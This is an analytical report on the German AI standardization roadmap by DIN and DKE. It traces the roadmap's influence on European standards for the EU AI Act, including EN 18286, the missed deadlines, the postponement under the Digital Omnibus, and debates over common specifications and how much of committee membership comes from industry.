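One of its first results was a guide for developers and testers. Users of the guide analyse the risks, set targets that are as measurable as possible, list the measures they will take and argue that these meet the targets. They also have to deal with conflicts, for instance when more transparency makes a system easier to attack. The guide puts much of the roadmap's procedure into usable form, but users still have to set and justify the targets for their own application.

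Two publicly funded projects focused on railways. KI-LOK developed test methods for AI in trains, using two cases: recognising objects on or near the track, and working out the train's own position. The safe.trAIn project dealt with how to demonstrate the safety of driverless regional trains. Projects focused on one field can address specific questions that a general scheme leaves open, such as how far ahead a train must detect a person on the track.

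DIN SPEC 92006 covers the requirements for AI test tools, which the roadmap had called for in Need 03-05. A faulty tool can undermine every result that depends on it. DIN and DKE wanted tools to show which part of a system they test, with how much data, and how stable the results are. DIN's *Umsetzung der Handlungsbedarfe der zweiten Ausgabe der Deutschen Normungsroadmap KI* (2024) lists the specification among the new projects.

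Progress was clearest in management systems. ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, and an independent body can certify that an organisation meets this standard. In the fraud example, the AI provider could be certified for how it manages risks and monitors its systems, but the certificate would not show how much fraud the rules catch. ISO/IEC 42001 also does not replace EN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act, which was still a draft in February 2026, as DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) shows.

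In its April 2024 report, DIN names only two measures under recommendation 1. One is the joint AI committee, which existed before the second edition. The other is the draft of ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems. Both are useful, but neither is a programme for testing AI products.

A year later, many aspects of the AI Act still needed defining before anyone could test systems carefully, according to *AI Act / KI-VO und Standardisierung* (Meyer-Vitali, 2025). André Meyer-Vitali works on trustworthy AI at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence.

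### MISSION KI and the missing national programme

The federal government did fund another scheme, MISSION KI, through its digital ministry. The national academy of engineering, acatech, ran it from May 2023 to December 2025. The original plan was a voluntary test seal, according to *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence* (2023) by VDE, the electrical engineering association behind DKE. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025) reports that the partners presented a "quality standard" and an online testing portal in November 2025. The "quality standard" is not a standard in DIN's sense, because a project consortium wrote it.

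OECD's *MISSION KI* describes a self-assessment for AI systems below the EU AI Act's high-risk threshold, especially those of start-ups and smaller firms. It covers six areas: data, non-discrimination, transparency, human oversight, reliability and AI-specific cybersecurity. The firm first works out how much protection its application needs in each area, though reliability always matters. For software that distributes electricity, for instance, non-discrimination matters little, but transparency is important because operators and regulators need to understand the software's decisions.

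The firm then grades its measures from A to D and backs up the grades with documents and technical tests. Where the need for protection is high, only an A is enough. The result applies only to the version the firm assessed, and it lapses if the system's purpose or operating conditions change significantly.

This avoids the threshold problem by tying the required grade to the application. But the result is weaker, because a pass means that the firm's measures appear appropriate, and the assessment doesn't quantify the remaining risk. Outside validation is optional, so a firm can pass on its own judgement. VDE also sells support for these assessments, which may help small firms but gives VDE a commercial interest in a scheme it helped to develop.

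MISSION KI drew on earlier German work, including the Fraunhofer test catalogue and the BSI's criteria for AI cloud services, but the links between the projects were still loose. In September 2024, a DIN/DKE group on AI testing listed "networking and integration" of existing solutions, including MISSION KI and ZERTIFIZIERTE KI, among its next steps, according to a presentation by Heß (2024).

The government does not appear to have funded the national programme as DIN and DKE proposed it. The coordination group had a federal mandate to implement the roadmap, as Elmas reports, but at the end of 2022 DIN and DKE were still asking for a certification budget. MISSION KI received 32 million euros of federal money, according to idw, a German science news service, but that sum covered the whole initiative, including AI centres in Berlin and Kaiserslautern. MISSION KI also differed from the proposal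 on the most important points: acatech ran it instead of the standards bodies and the BSI, it left out high-risk systems, and it did not require an independent certificate.

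## What was carried out and what reached the European standards for the AI Act

Most of the needs in the roadmap require far fewer resources than a national certification programme, because a committee can take them up in its ordinary work. DIN has published several counts of how many needs committees have taken up.

### How many needs DIN counts as met

DIN and DKE first reviewed progress on the 2020 edition in October 2022. They had addressed 46 of its 78 standardization needs to standards bodies. Existing standards or current projects covered 20 of these, and committees had started new projects for another 15. The remaining 11 had not progressed because the responsible committees lacked AI expertise or the need was too vague to become a project.

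In a later count, dated 5 February 2024, DIN divided the same 46 needs into four groups: met, under way, in preparation, and moved to the second edition. It lists the percentages (41, 31, 26 and 2) separately from these labels, so the reader has to infer which belongs to which. Most likely 41 percent, or 19 needs, were met. The "met" group is very unlikely to be the 2 percent, which is a single need, because several of the standards that DIN and DKE had matched to these needs, including ISO/IEC 42001, had been published by then.

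The second edition has 88 entries for standards bodies, out of 122 if the six main recommendations count. DIN published a first count in April 2024 and updated it in July, in October and in December:

| Status | 22 April | 9 July | 25 October | 4 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 10% | 15% | 18% | 19% |
| Partly met or under way | 52% | 51% | 62% | 64% |
| In preparation | 20% | 18% | 13% | 11% |
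| Not yet addressed | 18% | 13% | 4% | 2% |
| Will not be met | – | 3% | 3% | 4% |

The labels are again inferred. This matching fits best because the finished share grows from count to count while the share not yet started shrinks. If it is right, committees had finished about 17 of the 88 needs two years after publication and had at least started on most of the others.

The December 2024 count appears to be the latest, and there is no sign of a third edition of the roadmap. DIN's *Normen und Standards*, a paper on the federal government's technology agenda, refers to two AI roadmaps and calls for continued funding of AI standards work, but doesn't announce another.

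A need that DIN counts as covered didn't necessarily lead to a new standard. In 2022 DIN and DKE matched four of the first edition's needs only to documents dated 2018 to 2020, so the roadmap can't have prompted those documents. Some matches are also loose. For example, the first edition called for a "function reference model" so that systems could work together, and DIN and DKE matched this need to ISO/IEC 42001, which is about how an organisation manages AI.

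The new German projects are easier to credit to the roadmap. By December 2024, DIN listed 13, including documents on fairness in financial AI, connecting language models to knowledge graphs, and monitoring AI systems while they run. All 13 are specifications, not full standards. The recommendation to treat people as part of the system had not led to a project. DIN noted only that an ergonomics committee was discussing it.

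### From a German need to a European draft

Germany brings its standardization needs to the European level through the joint AI committee of DIN and DKE. According to DIN, the committee settles the German position and can propose new projects at any level. Experts who don't travel to the European and international meetings can still influence the position by taking part in Germany (DIN, 2019).

In 2024 the committee had so many projects that it set up four working groups, on foundational standards and conformity, data, trustworthiness, and applications. According to DIN's *Jahresbericht 2025*, these groups now discuss all the drafts, while the full committee prepares for the European and international plenary meetings. The groups met 35 times in 2025 and the full committee eight times. If JTC 21 circulates a draft on data quality, for instance, German experts agree on comments in a working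 group and send them back. Other countries also send comments, and JTC 21 has to reconcile them all.

DIN's IT committee, to which the joint committee belongs, gives international standards the highest priority. It supports a European project only when there is a specifically European need for it. Of the 35 standardization needs from the roadmap's first edition that had been taken up by October 2022, 27 went into ISO/IEC documents and only three into a draft intended for JTC 21, in line with this policy.

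One of those three was the initial criticality check, a quick test of whether a system could do serious harm. A group in the joint committee was drafting it under the working title "AI classification". But in February 2024, DIN listed ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard on assessing the impact of AI systems, as the response to this recommendation. DIN didn't mention a JTC 21 project, and the recommendation can't be traced further. The joint committee did complete a related German document, DIN/TS 92004, on identifying risks over an AI system's life. DIN promotes it as a way to make German approaches visible worldwide, but names no European standard based on it.

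The need for a standard on managing transparency got further. DIN and DKE matched it to ISO/IEC 12792, then a new international project, and by late 2024 there was a draft called DIN EN ISO/IEC 12792. The subject therefore reached European level, since the name means that ISO and IEC write the text, the European bodies adopt it as an EN, and DIN adopts the European version. DIN doesn't record who proposed the project or which passages came from German experts, so Germany's part in it is unknown.

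### Who set JTC 21's agenda

DIN and DKE write in the second edition that the first edition's recommendations were part of the basis for founding JTC 21 in 2021. This is plausible, because CEN and CENELEC had earlier run a Focus Group on AI, and a diagram by DIN shows an exchange with it about which standards were needed. The Focus Group also wrote its own roadmap, which covered subjects such as system architecture, transparency and accountability, so the German roadmap was one of at least two inputs. Even if the German roadmap helped to found the committee, that does not show that it determined the content of the committee's standards.

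Germany also supplied JTC 21's first chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, who worked at VDE. A chair can influence the pace and order of the work but has to seek consensus among all the countries. DIN does not run the committee's secretariat, though it runs those of the European committees on cybersecurity, quantum technologies and digital product passports. DIN staff helped JTC 21's working groups with individual projects in 2025. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* lists a German expert, Christian Grafenauer, as convenor, or leader, of the group drafting EN 18286, the quality management standard.

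Much of JTC 21's material comes from elsewhere, including the ISO/IEC standards that it adopts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. For the AI Act, the Commission's request determines the subjects. The draft request of May 2022 had ten, and the roadmap has something related to each:

| Commission's draft request | Related entry in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| Risk management | Need 03-03, on turning system risks into requirements for components |
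| Data quality and governance | Recommendation 2, on data infrastructure and quality |
| Logging | Need 08-17, on documenting the origin of models and data (a partial match) |
| Transparency for users | Need 08-16, on sufficient measures of transparency |
| Human oversight | Recommendation 3, on people as part of the system |
| Accuracy | Need 01-16, for language models |
| Robustness | Need 02-11, on tests and reference values |
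| Cybersecurity | Need 02-08, on a general security standard |
| Quality management | First edition's need for an AI management system |
| Conformity assessment | Recommendation 1, on testing and certification |

The overlap is weak evidence of German influence. The Commission took the subjects of its request from its own draft law, which the German working groups had also used from the start. The groups also had the draft request for seven months before the second edition of the roadmap came out. The draft request had no matching subject where the roadmap went beyond the law, for example on the energy consumption of AI systems.

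EN 18286 is a better test because it can be compared with ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard that the roadmap's first edition wanted Germany to support. JTC 21 did not simply adopt that standard for quality management under the Act because, according to BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), existing standards don't match the list of duties in Article 17. (BSI here is the British standards body, not the German security office.) For example, Article 17 requires a strategy for complying with the law, including conformity assessment, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent. EN 18286 therefore takes its structure and required content from Article 17, though German experts helped write it.

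### The first standard and the missed deadlines

DIN and DKE expected the harmonized standards by autumn 2024 and warned that the Act's transition periods were short. Companies would need time to apply the published standards, and notified bodies would need time to prepare.

The Commission issued its final standardisation request, M/593, in 2023, while the AI Act was still a draft. The Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* proposed a replacement to match the adopted text, and its later *Standardisation request AI Act* sets out the revised terms. CEN and CENELEC treat the revision, M/613, as an amendment to the first request.

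The standards bodies missed the Commission's deadline. DIN attributes this to serious difficulties in reaching consensus, while the work on digital product passports, which the Commission also requested, went well despite controversy. In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They aimed to have the standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026.

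JTC 21 met in Copenhagen a month later, with around 200 people registered, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission pressed for the "long-overdue" standards at the meeting and that several drafts were advancing at different speeds.

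EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard to be finished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026. The Commission then listed it in the Official Journal, and it became applicable as a harmonized standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It appears to be the only one listed so far, and it came about two years after DIN and DKE had expected the whole set.

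The listing also covers only part of what a provider needs. EN 18286 covers who is responsible within the provider's organisation, which procedures exist and how staff document their work. The requirements for the AI system itself are in Articles 9 to 15, and the Commission's request links the presumption of conformity to those articles. A firm that sells recruitment software can use EN 18286 to organise its testing, but it has no listed standard on how to measure the software's accuracy or what result is good enough.

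Companies had been counting on those standards. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, for *European AI Standards*, which calls harmonized standards "the cornerstone of efficient EU AI Act compliance".

The EU responded by postponing the duties for high-risk systems through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law's recitals (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) give the late standards as one reason for the postponement. Another was that member states were slow to set up their authorities and conformity assessment arrangements.

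DIN and DKE were right that the Act's schedule was a problem, but the committees also took longer than they had planned. The new dates also leave little time to apply the standards. EN 18286 took about three months from adoption to legal effect. If the other standards appeared at the end of 2026 and the Commission listed them as quickly, providers of recruitment software would have about eight months to apply them.

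### Whether common specifications should be a last resort

The delay made it more pressing to settle the dispute over common specifications, which are technical requirements written by the Commission itself. DIN and DKE wanted the Commission to use them only as a last resort, and the adopted Act comes close to that position. Under Article 41, the Commission may write them if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, ignore the terms of the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It may do so only if no standard is already listed or expected within a reasonable time.

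People who want the Commission to use this power more readily can cite the missed deadline. The Commission answers to elected institutions and can set its own deadline without waiting for consensus. Its specifications would also be free to read, whereas the German version of EN 18286 costs at least 149.80 euros, according to DIN (2026).

The opposing case is that the people who know how to test a model for robustness mostly work in companies, laboratories and universities, and many already sit on standards committees. Rules written in Brussels could also differ from ISO/IEC standards, and exporters would then have to test the same product twice. Such double testing would be a practical consequence of the parallel system DIN and DKE warned about. The Act reduces that risk by requiring the Commission to repeal specifications once it lists a standard covering the same requirements.

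CEN and CENELEC responded to criticism of the delay by promising "comprehensive, inclusive, and high-quality" standards and speeding up the work. The faster process weakens one of DIN and DKE's main arguments, that standards committees are more inclusive than the Commission, because it is hard for newcomers to join a small group of experts who were already active. National bodies can still comment on the group's drafts.

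Using Commission specifications only as a last resort is a sensible rule for test methods, provided that they are available when deadlines pass. In 2026 the EU chose to postpone the duties, which gave the committees time but also delayed the protection that the Act was meant to give people affected by high-risk systems. The Commission could instead have issued a temporary specification for the most delayed subjects, though it would have needed much the same experts to write it.

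### Whether industry-heavy committees should decide on rights

The second dispute is over who should make decisions that affect fundamental rights, such as how large a gap between women's and men's results a standard for recruitment software may allow. That limit affects how much protection applicants get, but they rarely take part in setting it.

DIN reports that by December 2024 it had brought 346 AI experts into standards work while implementing the roadmap's second edition. If the figures in DIN's chart follow the order of its legend, 168 of the experts (49 percent) came from companies and 19 came from foundations, citizens' associations and other non-profit organisations. Most of the 346 joined temporary groups, and 85 joined standards committees.

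The imbalance is hard to correct because participation takes money. DIN's IT committee treats market relevance as the most important criterion for accepting a project, and judges it partly by whether interested parties will provide the resources. It gives industry, public administration and research as examples of such parties. Few civil rights groups can pay an employee to attend meetings for years, as a large software company can.

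The European Ombudsman has looked into a complaint about the openness of AI standard-setting. The complainant had asked the Commission which transparency rules apply to CEN and CENELEC and how diverse the experts in JTC 21 are. The Commission replied in writing in January 2025 and met two of the complainant's representatives a week later.

The standards bodies can reply that participation is open and that groups outside industry do influence the result. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the consumer organisation ANEC says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pushed for clear consumer protection requirements. It also expects the standard to give consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI. Trade unions took part in the Copenhagen plenary.

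The European Commission also provides a public check by reviewing the substance of each finished standard before listing it, according to its *General FAQ*. But at that stage, a reviewer can more easily spot a missing requirement than reopen a choice between two measures of fairness that the committee made years earlier.

Standards committees are well placed to define how to measure and document a difference in outcomes. They have a much weaker claim to decide how much unequal treatment people must accept, because companies that would bear the cost of a strict limit help to set it. EN 18286 largely avoids this problem because it deals with procedures. The standards on risk management and data will be harder to write. Unless legislators or courts set the limits first, the committees must either set them or leave them to each provider.
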